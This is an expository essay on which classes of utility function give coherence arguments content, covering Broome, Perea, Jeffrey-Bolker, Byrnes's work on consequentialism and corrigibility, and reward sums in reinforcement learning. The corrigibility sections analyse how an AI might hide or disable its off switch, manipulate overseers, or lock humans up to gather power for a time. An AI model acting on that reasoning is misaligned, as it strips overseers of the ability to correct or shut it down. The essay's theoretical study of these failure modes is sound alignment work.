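Requiring v to ignore memories is one case of a general remedy. Let f be a rule that reduces each detailed state s to a short list of features, such as the city and the bank balance. Detailed states with the same list form one coarse state, and v(s) may depend only on f(s). If f keeps no features, all outcomes have the same value, and if it keeps a complete log, the restriction rules nothing out. Between these extremes, the restriction rules out some preferences, as it does for the robot on the rail when f keeps only the position.

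But someone has to choose f. Ngo considered using human judgement to choose it, so that outcomes differ only in features that people consider important, excluding features that are inherently spread over time. If those were included, outcomes could again depend on whole histories, as with the book that someone must read every year for a thousand years. He granted that the claim "sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent" would then have some content, but thought the standard arguments would no longer support it.

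Those arguments depend on an agent losing things that it values itself. Suppose an observer's list contains only cities and money, and the agent travels in a circle because it likes the view from the train. The observer would count the agent's $150 as wasted, but the agent spent it on three train rides that it values, so a process that removes waste would not be expected to remove them.

If the list instead includes whatever the agent cares about, the gap closes, but the restriction again rules nothing out. For the twitching robot, the list's only entry would be whether the robot had twitched as its wiring specifies. Researchers who prove theorems about power-seeking make this kind of choice when they pick a state model.

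A weaker version of the argument still holds. Before watching the agent, an observer can list what it might care about, and must not add to the list afterwards to make the behaviour fit. If the agent then goes in a circle, it either wastes money or cares about something missing from the list. The observer can't tell which, but has made a prediction that could fail.

### Maurice and the problem of emptiness

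Philosophers had this argument about human rationality well before anyone had it about AI. The central example, from the philosopher John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991), is Maurice, whose preferences are circular even though he can give a sensible reason for each. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home when he could be climbing would be cowardly.

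The usual response is to split staying at home into two outcomes. Staying at home after turning down Rome is pleasant, and staying at home after turning down mountaineering is shameful. Maurice ranks the first above Rome, Rome above mountaineering, and mountaineering above the second, so his preferences no longer form a circle. The philosopher James Dreier called this fine individuation.

The move works far too well. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, sets out a scheme that removes any circle of three. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, replace A with two outcomes, "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C". The ranking is then

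A (over B) ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A (over C),

which is transitive. Filipović's example of what this lets in is Herb, who wants only a high return on his investments. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault shares, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying certain shares when certain others are on offer. Few people would call Herb rational, but the scheme accommodates him as easily as Maurice. Broome asked, "Where will it all end?"

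Broome was arguing against a view that philosophers trace to David Hume. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) distinguishes a moderate version of this view from an extreme one. A moderate Humean holds that only combinations of preferences can be irrational, never a single preference. An extreme Humean allows any combination. If agents may distinguish outcomes however they like, transitivity no longer rules out any pattern of choices, and the moderate position becomes the extreme one. This is the same problem as with coarse and fine states, but the dispute here is over who counts as rational rather than what a machine will do.

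Broome used reason to limit the splitting, and offered two rules for doing so. Both depend on what he called a justifier, a difference between two outcomes that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The first rule treats outcomes as distinct exactly when they differ by a justifier. The second allows an agent to tell outcomes apart as finely as it likes, but requires indifference between any two that don't differ by a justifier. Broome regarded the rules as equivalent. Cowardice is a justifier if it makes Maurice's day at home worse. If turning down the mountains isn't cowardly, reason requires Maurice to be indifferent between the two ways of staying at home, and his circular preferences are irrational. A Humean can't accept either rule, because each makes some individual preferences irrational.

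Dreier wanted to keep the moderate position, and proposed asking Maurice whether he prefers "staying at home, having turned down Rome" to mountaineering. Maurice could never face this choice, because offering him mountaineering changes what staying at home means. But if he has the preference, he cares about the relation between the alternatives, and his preferences only appear circular. If he hadn't noticed the circle, or had noticed and didn't care, his preferences are irrational.

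Mamou argues that passing this test is neither necessary nor sufficient, using two variations on the Maurice example. Mauricette has the same circular preferences for different reasons. She loves skiing, loves Rome even more, and feels homesick in Rome whenever she could have stayed at home. Her preferences seem as reasonable as Maurice's, yet she fails the test because she would choose skiing over a day at home in any circumstances. Alanis resembles Mauricette, except that when Rome was the alternative, she finds staying at home such a relief that she ranks it above skiing. She passes the test, although that preference isn't the reason her preferences are circular. Dreier could repair the test by asking about every such impossible pair, but then agents would have to settle many imaginary choices before anyone could call them rational.

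A further drawback of Dreier's test for an AI agent is that the pairs it uses are impossible to offer, so the agent's behaviour can never reveal its preferences between them. An observer would have to read those preferences from the agent's internal workings or rely on what the agent says.

### Whether Broome's rule could define a class for AI agents

Broome's rule seems to give the coarse-state remedy what it needs, a way to choose the features by reason rather than by an observer's taste. It would also exclude the twitching robot's function, assuming that nothing makes it rational to prefer left-right to right-left.

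To apply the rule, though, we need to know which differences are justifiers, and Filipović doubts that anyone can say without arguing in a circle. He changes Maurice's story so that cowardice plays no part. If Maurice stayed at home, he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. Whether feeling silly justifies a preference depends on whether it changes the value of staying at home, and that depends on whether Maurice can rationally distinguish the outcomes in the first place. If silliness does count, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred of certain pairs of shares doesn't.

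Even with a complete list of justifiers, Broome's rule would only cover how agents ought to be, while the argument about AI depends on how they will be. Coherence arguments connect the two by pointing to losses, but an agent that breaks Broome's rule need not lose anything it values. Suppose the robot will pay a penny to go left-right instead of right-left. Broome may call the preference unreasonable, but the robot gets what it paid for, and as long as its preferences are otherwise transitive, no trader can take its money through a cycle of trades. Becoming more capable would give the robot no reason to become indifferent between the two routes.

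The rule also fits badly with the agents that people worry about most. For Broome, a difference between outcomes justifies a preference if it makes one of them better or worse. Consider a paperclip maximiser, a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible. Once there are more paperclips than anybody needs, another one makes the world no better, so the rule would require the machine to be indifferent to it. A class of utility functions built on Broome's rule would therefore exclude the paperclip maximiser by definition. That would be reassuring only if there were some reason to think that capable machines must respond to goodness, which is a much larger claim than the one the rule was meant to help with.

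### Consequences relative to a stated structure

Mamou thinks decision theory doesn't determine which description of a choice is legitimate. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose axioms are among the standard ones, required a description of the possible states of the world to "leave no relevant aspect undescribed", where what is relevant depends on what the agent cares about. The theory applies once someone has supplied the description. A careful definition can at least make that description explicit, as the game theorist Perea does in *Consequentialism in dynamic games* (2025).

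Perea defines a consequence structure as a pair (C, c), where C is a finite set of consequences and c assigns one of them to every combination of the players' strategies. The structure belongs to a particular player and records what that player considers important. A player is consequentialist relative to (C, c) if, given a belief about what the others will do, the player's ranking of any two strategies depends only on the probabilities that those strategies give to the consequences in C.

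His example is an argument with a friend called Barbara. You can stay, leave calmly, or leave and slam the door, and if you stay, Barbara will either shout or not. Suppose you would slam the door if you thought she would have shouted, and leave calmly if you thought she wouldn't have. Game theorists normally identify consequences with sequences of actions that actually occur. In that structure, "leave and slam the door" is a single consequence whatever Barbara would have done, so a belief about what she would have done can't affect how a consequentialist ranks the two ways of leaving. Your belief does affect which one you choose, so you aren't a consequentialist relative to that structure.

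You become an expected utility maximizer if C also includes what Barbara would have done. Your utility can then be 1 if you slam the door when she would have shouted or leave calmly when she wouldn't have, and 0 otherwise. If p is the probability that she would have shouted, slamming the door has expected utility p and leaving calmly has 1 − p, so you slam it exactly when p is above one half.

The example shows that preferences can distinguish outcomes more finely than whole histories do. This qualifies the claim that utility functions over histories exclude nothing. They exclude no policy, but they do exclude preferences that vary with beliefs about what would have happened. An observer could detect such preferences only by knowing your beliefs and seeing how your choices change with them, because a single slammed door is also consistent with caring only about histories.

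Perea separates this notion from the stronger one that writers usually assume, in which a utility function on C governs the player's preferences. The stronger notion always implies the weaker, but the weaker does not always imply the stronger, as he shows with a game of three players who observe one another's past moves imperfectly. The utility function adds the requirement that the strength of preferring x to y, plus that of preferring y to z, must equal that of preferring x to z. He proves that the two notions coincide in several kinds of game when the consequences are sequences of actual actions, the player's preferences have an expected-utility representation, and none of the player's strategies is weakly dominated. These kinds include any game with two players who never forget what they did or knew. An AI agent with a perfect memory falls under this result if one treats its environment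 as the other player.

State-based utility can be defined in the same way, by calling an agent's utility function state-based relative to a stated C. The claim is then either true or false. Maurice's circle violates consequentialism if C contains only the places where he might spend the day, but not if C also records what he turned down. Herb's circle violates it if C contains only returns on investment, which by his own account are all he wants.

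Perea doesn't specify which set of consequences C to use, and follows the economist Peter Hammond in holding that consequences should contain everything the decision maker might care about. An observer trying to predict an unfamiliar agent doesn't know what that includes, and so still doesn't know how finely to divide outcomes. Filipović suggests that we stop splitting outcomes and accept that requirements such as transitivity hold in some domains and not in others. We could then expect a trading program to be coherent about money but not necessarily about everything else.

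### Values without complete worlds

All the approaches so far start from a set of outcomes, coarse or fine. Abram Demski, who doubted that the world divides neatly into momentary states, also argues against a broader assumption that he calls reductive utility. It holds that an agent's beliefs and preferences are ultimately about complete physical configurations of the universe, and that its utility function is a computable function of those configurations. Demski objects that an agent can care about everyday things without having a position on fundamental physics, and that reasonable goals can be uncomputable.

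Some goals are easy to understand but have utility functions that no program can compute. For example, an agent might want a button pressed at least once in an endless future, so that a history has utility 1 if the button is ever pressed and 0 otherwise. A program that computes this utility must give an answer after reading a finite part of the history. If the button hasn't been pressed in that part, the right answer could still be 0 or 1, however long that part is.

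Demski prefers a theory developed in the 1960s by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. In it, the agent assigns both probabilities and values to propositions, such as "somebody presses the button at some time". One rule connects them. If A and B can't both be true, and at least one of them has some chance of being true, then

u(A or B) = [P(A)u(A) + P(B)u(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

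The value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could come true, weighted by their probabilities. The agent can value the button being pressed at 1 and its never being pressed at 0 without computing anything about complete histories. Bolker's version assumes that every proposition with some chance of being true can be divided into more specific ones, so there is no most specific description for a utility function to assign a value to.

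This removes the need to settle what a complete outcome is, but it doesn't restrict what an agent may value. The proposition "the robot twitches as its wiring specifies" can have value 1 and its negation value 0, in which case the robot again achieves the highest possible value.

The theory does better when an agent's picture of the world changes. An eighteenth-century householder might want a warm house and believe that heat is an invisible fluid called caloric. Her utility function might take complete worlds as inputs, with each world a list of how much caloric is where. The function becomes useless once she learns that heat is the motion of molecules, because it assigns numbers only to worlds that she no longer thinks possible. She needs a translation from the old worlds to the new ones, which the function doesn't contain. If she instead values the proposition "the house is warm", she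 can keep that value, provided that she can still tell when the proposition is true.

New knowledge can also divide a proposition she had treated as one. Suppose she values a warm house at 10, and then learns that one warm house in ten is full of poisonous fumes from the stove. She might now value a warm house with clean air at 20 and one with fumes at −80, which averages to 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 80 = 10. Or she might value both at 10 and not care about the fumes. Both options satisfy the averaging rule, and her old preferences give no basis for choosing between them, because she formed them before she could tell the two cases apart. Similarly, if a designer fixes an AI's list of features in advance, the list includes only distinctions the designer knew how to make, and the agent may later discover others that the designer would have cared about.

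## Goals that concern only the future

Another restriction on utility functions allows outcomes to be described in any detail but requires the agent to care only about what happens after it acts. Steve Byrnes described this class in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021), where he asked whether an AI with such goals could ever be trusted to let people switch it off. He called these goals "consequentialist", a word several of his readers used more broadly.

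### Byrnes's definition

An agent choosing between two courses of action has what Byrnes calls preferences over future states if its choice depends on the state of the world after the course of action is over, and typically long after. With any other kind of preference, the choice can depend on anything, including what happens along the way. If the course of action ends at time T, then under a strict version of the definition, two histories have the same utility whenever they are identical from T onwards.

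Byrnes illustrated the difference with a restaurant customer borrowed from Yudkowsky. The customer pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap back. If he cares about which pizza he ends up eating, he has wasted two cents. But if he doesn't care about pizza and enjoys making the waiter run to the kitchen, he has spent two cents on something he wanted. A commenter objected that a running waiter and a laughing customer are also a future state. That is true when the customer places his order, but Byrnes counts the future from the end of the course of action, when the waiter has stopped running. The difference can be slight, though. A customer who wanted a funny story to tell the next day would act the same way, and his goal would be about the future.

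Byrnes first called the other kind of preference "preferences over trajectories". He meant this as broadly as possible, including even a rule against turning left at this moment, which ranks every history in which the agent turns left now below every history in which it doesn't. The term confused readers. It also doesn't separate the two kinds of preference, because a trajectory includes its ending, so a preference about the ending is also a preference over trajectories. Byrnes replaced it with "any other kind of preference", which he thought was equally correct and easier to follow.

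The definition allows the agent to care about more than one date. Byrnes said that he would still have purely consequentialist preferences if he cared about the universe in both 3000 AD and 4000 AD. He was replying to a commenter who described an agent that wants diamonds while the stars last and paperclips afterwards. The definition requires that moments during the course of action not play a big role in the decision. The class therefore includes some functions that fit none of the three readings of "over states". For example, an agent might want the world in 4000 to be exactly as it was in 3000. Unless the later state records the earlier one, no sum of separate values for the two dates can express this preference.

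The weak point of the definition is T. One reader remarked that only an agent that sets everything in motion and then stops has a clear "after". An AI that runs a factory for centuries is still acting in 3000 AD. That year comes after a plan that ends in 2030 but during one that ends in 3500, so a utility function about the year 3000 can count as concerning only the future for one decision but not for another.

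Byrnes treats the class as a matter of degree. If an agent acts optimally on preferences about the world in ten years, an observer can tell that it is after something without knowing what, because it will almost certainly gather power on the way. An agent that always acts on preferences about the world in five seconds looks much less like it is after something. Byrnes said he normally meant long-term consequences, and might have left out "long-term" by accident or to keep his title short.

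### The agent that only wiggles its arm

In the comments on the essay, Byrnes tested what counts as consequentialist with the example of an agent that wiggles its arm in every situation and does nothing else. He wouldn't call it consequentialist, but he suspected that one commenter would, because the wiggling is a consequence of the agent's policy.

The commenter replied that the word applies more to a process of choosing than to an agent. An engineer who writes code to make a robot wiggle its arm chooses the code partly for its consequences and partly for other reasons, such as whether colleagues can read it. The code itself most likely compares no options, so it makes no sense to ask whether it compares them by their consequences. Even code that did search through possible actions could probably find the wiggle in some easier way than predicting how the world would respond to each one.

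Byrnes agreed that he had been thinking of agents that search through plans and pick one. But he separated long-term consequences from everything else, while the commenter separated all consequences, long-term and short-term, from superficial features of a plan. On either view, whether an agent belongs to the class depends on how it chooses, so the classification doesn't apply to the twitching robot, which doesn't choose.

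If we apply the strict definition to behaviour alone, it excludes any utility function that ranks wiggling above keeping still when the wiggle leaves no trace after T. But a worn joint or a memory counts as a trace, so the definition excludes little unless we also limit how finely the agent may distinguish later states.

### Remaining in control and ending up in control

Byrnes needed the definition for a question about corrigibility. In the narrow sense he used, a corrigible AI lets people shut it down or change its goals. It doesn't disable its off switch, and repairs it if it breaks, but it doesn't press the switch itself or talk anyone into pressing it. Byrnes doubted that preferences purely over future states could produce such behaviour, and he proposed combining them with a goal of another kind. His example is a paperclip maximiser that scores each plan on how well it fits two ideas,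 "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control", and picks a plan that does well on both.

The goal "the humans will ultimately wind up in control" concerns only the future, so it permits an AI to disempower people for a time. Suppose that if the AI lets people overrule it throughout, there is a 90% chance that they will end up in control, since they might lose it for good through some blunder of their own. If the AI instead locks them up somewhere safe, gathers all the power it can and hands this over later, the chance is 99%. An AI that wants people to wind up in control will therefore lock them up, but one that wants them to remain in control will not, because doing so would take away their control immediately.

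One commenter saw no boundary here, because he thought "the human remains in control" was clearly a preference about the future, namely that the human is in control at every future moment. He is right if the future begins now, but Byrnes's future begins when the plan is complete, and the imprisonment is over by then. Whatever we call this goal, it has to require human control at every moment. If the AI instead maximized the total years of human control, it would take away one year to add two later.

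Byrnes had also written that earlier researchers were looking for a corrigible utility function over future states. A reader checked and found that one of the papers instead defined rewards on histories. Another assigned values to triples of an action, an observation and a second action, which were the complete histories of its three-step scenario. Byrnes admitted that he hadn't read the first paper and added a correction to the essay.

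The proposal is only a sketch, and critics attacked its lack of detail. One pointed out that a plan with three stars for paperclips and five for control has the same average as a plan with the scores reversed, though people would much prefer the first. Byrnes suggested the AI might also need a minimum score for control, but left the question open. Another critic asked him to write the control goal as mathematics for a toy environment, since conflicts between goals can go unnoticed when the goals are vague. Byrnes replied that nobody knows how to formalise it, but that nobody knows how to formalise "going to the football game" either, and people use that idea without difficulty even though it mixes actions, expectations and context. He said he was rebutting the claim that this line of research is doomed, not offering a plan that would work, and that he had become somewhat more sceptical of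 the research over the years.

He accepted the drawback that an AI that also cares about human control will make fewer paperclips than one that cares only about future paperclips. Similarly, the central argument of *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* is that safety doesn't require developers to build AI systems with long-term consequentialist motivations that people would be happy to see optimised extremely hard.

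Such a goal might not last. Byrnes argued that an AI would not plan to make itself incorrigible, since such a plan would score badly on human control, but that it might still do so by accident. Jeremy Gillen, another alignment researcher, later argued that goals about the agent's own conduct are fragile. For example, an AI that objects to committing murder itself might build a successor without that objection, whereas an AI that wants more people to live will build one that wants this too. Byrnes answered that "people stay in control" concerns the world and doesn't mention the AI, so it should pass to successors even though it isn't only about the distant future. He thinks a goal can avoid referring to the agent without being only about the future.

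### What would have happened otherwise

The commenter who discussed the arm also objected to Byrnes's use of "consequentialist". A preference over trajectories is still a preference about what happens in the physical world, he argued, and is if anything the purest form of consequentialism. He offered a definition. Let d(π) be the history that results from deploying a policy π. A function u that ranks policies is consequentialist if, for some function v,

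u(π) = v(d(π)),

so that a policy's value depends only on what happens when it runs. As a use of the word, this is reasonable. But every utility function over histories is consequentialist in this sense, and Shah's construction showed that such functions exclude no policy. Byrnes's narrower sense is the one that might support a prediction.

The same commenter's more serious objection was that human control is a fact about what would happen, not about what does happen. People control an AI if it would turn off if they wanted it to, and this can be true even if nobody ever tries to turn it off. Byrnes replied with a ranking of histories that he thought captured what he wanted. The best history is one where he doesn't press the off switch, the second best is one where he presses it and the AI turns off, and the worst is one where he presses it and the AI stays on. The commenter answered that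 an AI with this ranking has a reason to manipulate him or force him not to press the switch. The ranking depends only on whether the press and the shutdown occur together, but Byrnes wants the press to cause the shutdown.

To see the difficulty, let a history have utility a if nobody presses the switch, b if somebody presses it and the AI turns off, and 0 if somebody presses it and the AI stays on, where a and b are positive. If p is the probability that somebody presses,

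- obeying the switch has expected utility (1 − p)a + pb, and
- ignoring it has expected utility (1 − p)a.

Obeying is better whenever p is above 0, but the AI may also be able to change p. If a is larger than b, it does best to hide the switch, and if b is larger, to get somebody to press it. If a and b are equal, an AI that obeys gains nothing by changing p, but an AI that would ignore the switch does equally well if it hides it. Any further goal that is easier to achieve while running, such as making paperclips, then makes hiding the switch the better choice. Once the AI has made sure that nobody will press the switch, it also has no reason to repair it if it breaks. Byrnes mentions a similar defect in an earlier method by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, which is meant to make an AI indifferent to being switched off. Such an AI apparently wouldn't fix a broken switch either.

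A utility function suggested in a related discussion gives 0 to any history in which the AI disables its switch, and otherwise a positive value that depends on the final state. This rules out disabling the switch, but the participant who relayed the suggestion called it hacky because it just singles out the bad action. The participant also noted that manipulating people could still be optimal.

Byrnes suggested a broader approach that views each complete history from outside, including what goes on inside the AI's own program, and scores it for how corrigible the AI is. Histories in which the AI manipulates people would score badly. The commenter granted that this would secure corrigibility without leaving consequentialism, but saw a problem of self-reference. Suppose that in the best history the AI runs tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other side's last move. An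 AI that searches through many strategies and settles on tit-for-tat can't bring that history about, because it is running a different and larger program. One could rewrite the ranking from the AI's own point of view, leaving out the details of its program, but the AI would then be imitating another kind of agent and might inherit its properties or break.

Whether a utility function over histories can express a preference for control therefore depends on what the histories include. If they leave out the AI's program, two AIs can produce the same history even though only one would have obeyed the switch, and no function of states or histories can assign a higher value to that one. Perea's example of the slammed door has the same structure, because it depends on what Barbara would have done.

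### Utility over policies

The commenter himself suggested attaching utility to policies. A function u(π) can give 1 to an AI that would obey the off switch and 0 to one that wouldn't, even if nobody ever touches the switch. He had first tried rewarding states from which people could still switch the AI off, but whether they could depends on what the AI would do in those states. The reward would then depend on the policy, whereas an ordinary state-based reward can be calculated without knowing the policy.

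He thought utility over policies was probably the most general kind, and therefore far too general. Given a way to predict a policy's results, any utility function over states or histories can be turned into one over policies. The class also includes absurd goals. His example is maximizing a single weight in a neural network, the one at position (198, 8, 2) in layer 57. The class even includes a function that makes the coin-tossing robot's policy the only optimal one, by giving that policy 1 and every other policy 0. No utility function over histories can do this, so utility over policies restricts what an agent might want even less than utility over histories does.

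He wanted a middle ground that would allow claims about what would have happened but exclude most of the nonsense. One idea was to write u(π) = r(f(π)), where f extracts some features of the policy and r assigns them a value. The features could include how the AI would respond if someone pressed the switch, even if no one does. He said he didn't know how to formalise the idea in general, and someone would still have to choose f, as with coarse states.

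### The dispute over what Yudkowsky meant

Byrnes returned to the subject in *Foom and Doom 2* (2025), an essay on why he expects aligning future AI to be hard. Near the end, he explained why he is still less pessimistic than Yudkowsky and listed consequentialist preferences as one of three points on which they differ. He wrote that Yudkowsky and some others seem to expect superintelligent AI to behave like a pure consequentialist, "at least as a strong default". He thought this expectation lay behind Yudkowsky's view that corrigibility is "anti-natural", meaning contrary to how capable minds tend to work.

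Gillen objected that none of Byrnes's links showed Yudkowsky holding this view. He found that Yudkowsky's essay on coherence usually makes clear what the agent in each example wants. A hospital administrator, for instance, cares only about the number of lives saved. Yudkowsky also discusses someone who values feeling certain while making a decision, which is a goal about the course of action itself. He says that such a goal isn't mathematically improper, but that it is a poor reason to choose badly when millions of dollars or human lives are at stake. A second critic added that papers from Yudkowsky's institute generally define utility over whole trajectories of the environment. He also cited Yudkowsky's work on decision theory, in which a choice determines which possible world is real and doesn't only cause later states.

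Byrnes thought decision theory was irrelevant, because it tells agents how to pursue their desires, whatever those desires are about. His main argument was that one cannot predict anything about an agent's behaviour from the fact that it maximises utility unless one also knows what its utility depends on. Yudkowsky's essay discusses whether humans could see an AI "shooting itself in the foot", which no observer could ever see without some assumption about the AI's goals. Byrnes concluded that either Yudkowsky was silently assuming goals about the future or his essay is full of errors. Byrnes had also cited Yudkowsky's argument that an AI which wants whatever future its overseer would want might still resist shutdown, and might take the overseer's brain apart to learn what that future is. He held that most of this argument is trivially false unless the AI's goals are purely about the future.

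Gillen's quotations are good evidence that Yudkowsky allows goals of other kinds. The dilemma doesn't refute this, because an author can assume particular goals in each example without expecting every AI to have them. But Byrnes is right that the general conclusion needs a restriction. Gillen agreed, and proposed basing the restriction on what people know about an AI in advance, chiefly that it is useful for certain tasks and can overcome a wide range of obstacles. He also said that he himself had once read too much into Yudkowsky's arguments. Byrnes remained unconvinced about Yudkowsky but added a caveat to his essay. He guessed that Yudkowsky would answer correctly if asked directly, but that he had not applied the point throughout the rest of his thinking. The two men largely agreed about AI itself, since both expect advanced systems to have a mixture of goals.

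### How much coherence arguments need

Gillen argued that coherence arguments don't require an agent's goal to be about a single future moment. They still work if the agent cares about several moments, longer periods, or an integral over time. They start to fail only when the agent's strong preferences about its immediate actions outweigh its preferences about everything that follows from them.

Suppose the restaurant customer cares about which pizza is in front of him at eight o'clock and again at nine, and makes his two swaps at seven. At both later times he has the pizza he started with and two cents less, so the swaps are still a waste even though he cares about more than one moment. Now suppose he also enjoys each swap as much as having another f cents. The two swaps cost him 2 cents and give him pleasure worth 2f cents, so they are a waste only if f is below 1. An integral over time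 can therefore include the moment of acting without weakening the argument much, provided that later moments count for much more.

The other participant replied that people often have strong preferences about their immediate actions. Many won't lie, even when lying would serve their goals and they are sure nobody would find out. He expected capable AI systems to develop similar preferences, because others cooperate more readily with an agent that visibly has them. Gillen largely agreed, but said an agent governed only by such preferences would be fairly useless, since an agent usually needs a goal beyond new obstacles to get around them. He thought it could be reasonable to model an agent as pursuing future goals whenever no rule about its immediate conduct determines what it does.

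That approximation works well for rules that rarely conflict with an agent's goals. For example, a person who refuses to commit murder can get rich almost as easily as one who would. The approximation works badly for predicting whether an AI will accept correction, because it leaves out the occasions when a rule about human control matters most, such as when someone tries to switch the AI off.

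## Utility as a sum over moments

Another restriction requires the value of a history to be a sum with one term for each moment. Reinforcement learning relies on such sums, so this class of utility functions has exact definitions, unlike the class of goals about the future. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, proposed in 2004 that the restriction excludes no goals. According to his reward hypothesis, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a number the agent receives at each step.

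### What the rewards may depend on

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, write the return of an endless history as

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …,

where sₜ is the state at step t and aₜ is the action taken there. Each reward depends on a single transition, which consists of a state, an action and the state that follows. Researchers call such a reward Markov. How much the sum rules out depends on what R can take into account:

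- The latest transition. Any deterministic policy that responds only to the present state is optimal for some Markov reward. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give the reward: +1 if the agent takes the action that the policy specifies, and −1 otherwise. Rewards of 0 and −1 also work when actions can end the run early.
- The transition and the time. The twitching robot now fits as well. Its reward is −1 for every twitch except a left twitch at the first step and a right twitch at the second.
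- The whole past. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, note that one can pay the agent the change in utility at each step, r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h), where h is the history so far and t is the newest transition. Over a finite run, these changes add up to the utility of the whole history, less a constant, so these sums exclude nothing, just like states that keep a log. The agent generally needs a complete memory to calculate its rewards.

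If rewards can depend on actions as well as states, a sum of Markov rewards rules out only behaviour that needs memory. Whenever an agent maximising such a sum has a best policy, at least one of its best policies depends only on the present state. The sum rules out more behaviour if rewards depend only on the state reached, as *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* showed for a fully connected world.

### An agent that wants the same colour twice

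Suppose an agent picks a red or a blue bead, then picks another, and wants the two to match. It ranks red-red and blue-blue above both mixed pairs. Suppose also that its utility is a sum r₁(first bead) + r₂(second bead), where r₁ and r₂ can be any two functions. Then

r₁(red) + r₂(red) > r₁(red) + r₂(blue), so r₂(red) > r₂(blue), and

r₁(blue) + r₂(blue) > r₁(blue) + r₂(red), so r₂(blue) > r₂(red).

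These can't both be true, so no such sum exists. Letting the rewards differ by step wouldn't help, because they already do, and a discount factor would only rescale r₂.

Any sum over the two picks must satisfy

U(red, red) + U(blue, blue) = U(red, blue) + U(blue, red).

Many ordinary goals violate this equation. Suppose a woman either promises on Monday to help a friend move house or doesn't, and on Tuesday she either helps or doesn't. Helping is worth 5 to her if she promised and 1 if she didn't, and not helping is worth 0 either way. She always prefers to help, but 5 + 0 is not 1 + 0, so these numbers can't be written as a value for Monday plus a value for Tuesday.

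A Markov reward can express the bead agent's goal if the state includes the last bead. The reward for a transition can then be 1 if the colours match and 0 if they don't. In *States as goal-directed concepts*, Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024) describe a general class of such goals, which score a history based on how often each observation follows each action and each action follows each observation. They suggest that these goals fit people who play games, make art or meditate, who often say they want their skill to match the challenge.

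Some goals still don't fit when the window is two steps wide. Suppose the agent picks three beads and wants the first and third to match. If we hold the middle bead fixed, the term for the first two beads depends only on the first, and the term for the last two depends only on the third, so the same contradiction follows. A three-step window would fit this goal, and a window as wide as the history fits every goal.

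### The axioms behind a sum

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms give each history a number but do not divide that number into parts. Economists studied when such a division is possible long before reinforcement learning existed. In 1960 Tjalling Koopmans proposed a condition called stationarity. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh describe it as the requirement that changing the initial segment two outcomes share should not affect how they compare. Much of the older theory of additive utility also assumed that any result in one period could follow any result in the period before. This isn't true of histories, since an agent that is in Paris at noon can't be in Tokyo a minute later. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh therefore needed stronger axioms.

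Their memorylessness axiom resembles stationarity. Write ≿ for "is at least as good as", and τ·L for a lottery L over continuations with the history τ placed in front. For all lotteries L and M that begin where τ ends,

τ·L ≿ τ·M exactly when L ≿ M.

Together with the four original axioms, this holds exactly when there are numbers r(t) and m(t) for each transition t, with m(t) positive, such that

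u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ),

where the empty history has utility 0. An agent that picks twenty beads could produce 1,048,576 different histories. If its preferences are memoryless and every pick leaves it in the same state, four numbers describe them all: r and m for a red bead, and r and m for a blue one.

Because of the multiplier m(t), an agent with memoryless preferences need not have a utility function that is a sum over moments. Suppose an investor starts with £1 and maximises her expected final wealth. In the first year her money either doubles or stays the same, and in the second it either triples or stays the same. Whatever happened in the first year, she prefers tripling in the second, so her preferences are memoryless. Her four possible final amounts are £6, £2, £3 and £1. If her utility were a sum of one term for each year, 6 + 1 would equal 2 + 3, which it doesn't. The logarithms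 of these amounts do form a sum and rank the amounts correctly, but they misrepresent her attitude to risk. She prefers a fair coin toss between £6 and £1 to one between £2 and £3, whereas someone maximising the expected logarithm would be indifferent.

*Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models* (2025) shows that when rewards multiply over time instead of adding up, even states that the agent eventually leaves can make the expected value infinite. For example, suppose every step triples the investor's money and the game ends after each step with probability one half. Her expected winnings are 3/2 + 9/4 + 27/8 + …, which grows without bound. If each step instead added £3, her expected winnings would be £6.

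To get a plain sum, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh replace memorylessness with additivity. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be histories that end in the same state. Then for all lotteries L and M that start there, all lotteries N and K, and every probability p,

p(τ₁·L) + (1 − p)N ≿ p(τ₁·M) + (1 − p)K

must hold exactly when the same statement with τ₂ in place of τ₁ holds. They admit that the axiom is hard to interpret. An alternative, which they trace to work from 1976, is to keep memorylessness and add

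½(τ₁·τ₃) + ½(τ₂·τ₄) ∼ ½(τ₁·τ₄) + ½(τ₂·τ₃),

where ∼ means that the agent is indifferent. In other words, if two beginnings are equally likely and so are two endings, the agent doesn't care which beginning goes with which ending. The investor does care, as her coin tosses show. So does the bead agent, which prefers a toss between the two matching pairs to a toss between the two mixed ones. The bead agent also violates memorylessness, because it wants red after red and blue after blue.

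Bowling and colleagues cover discounted and undiscounted sums with a single axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It requires each transition t to have a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all lotteries A and B over histories,

[1/(1 + γ(t))](t·A) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))]B ∼ [1/(1 + γ(t))](t·B) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))]A.

This means that placing t in front of both A and B multiplies the strength of the agent's preference between them by γ(t). If γ(t) is 1, all the weights are one half. In that case, for example, an agent about to toss a coin to choose between two holidays must not mind which one of the two will begin with a day of queuing.

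The proof that this gives a sum is short. Let B be the empty history, which has utility 0, and let r(t) be the utility of t alone. Taking expected utilities on both sides and multiplying by 1 + γ(t) gives

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A),

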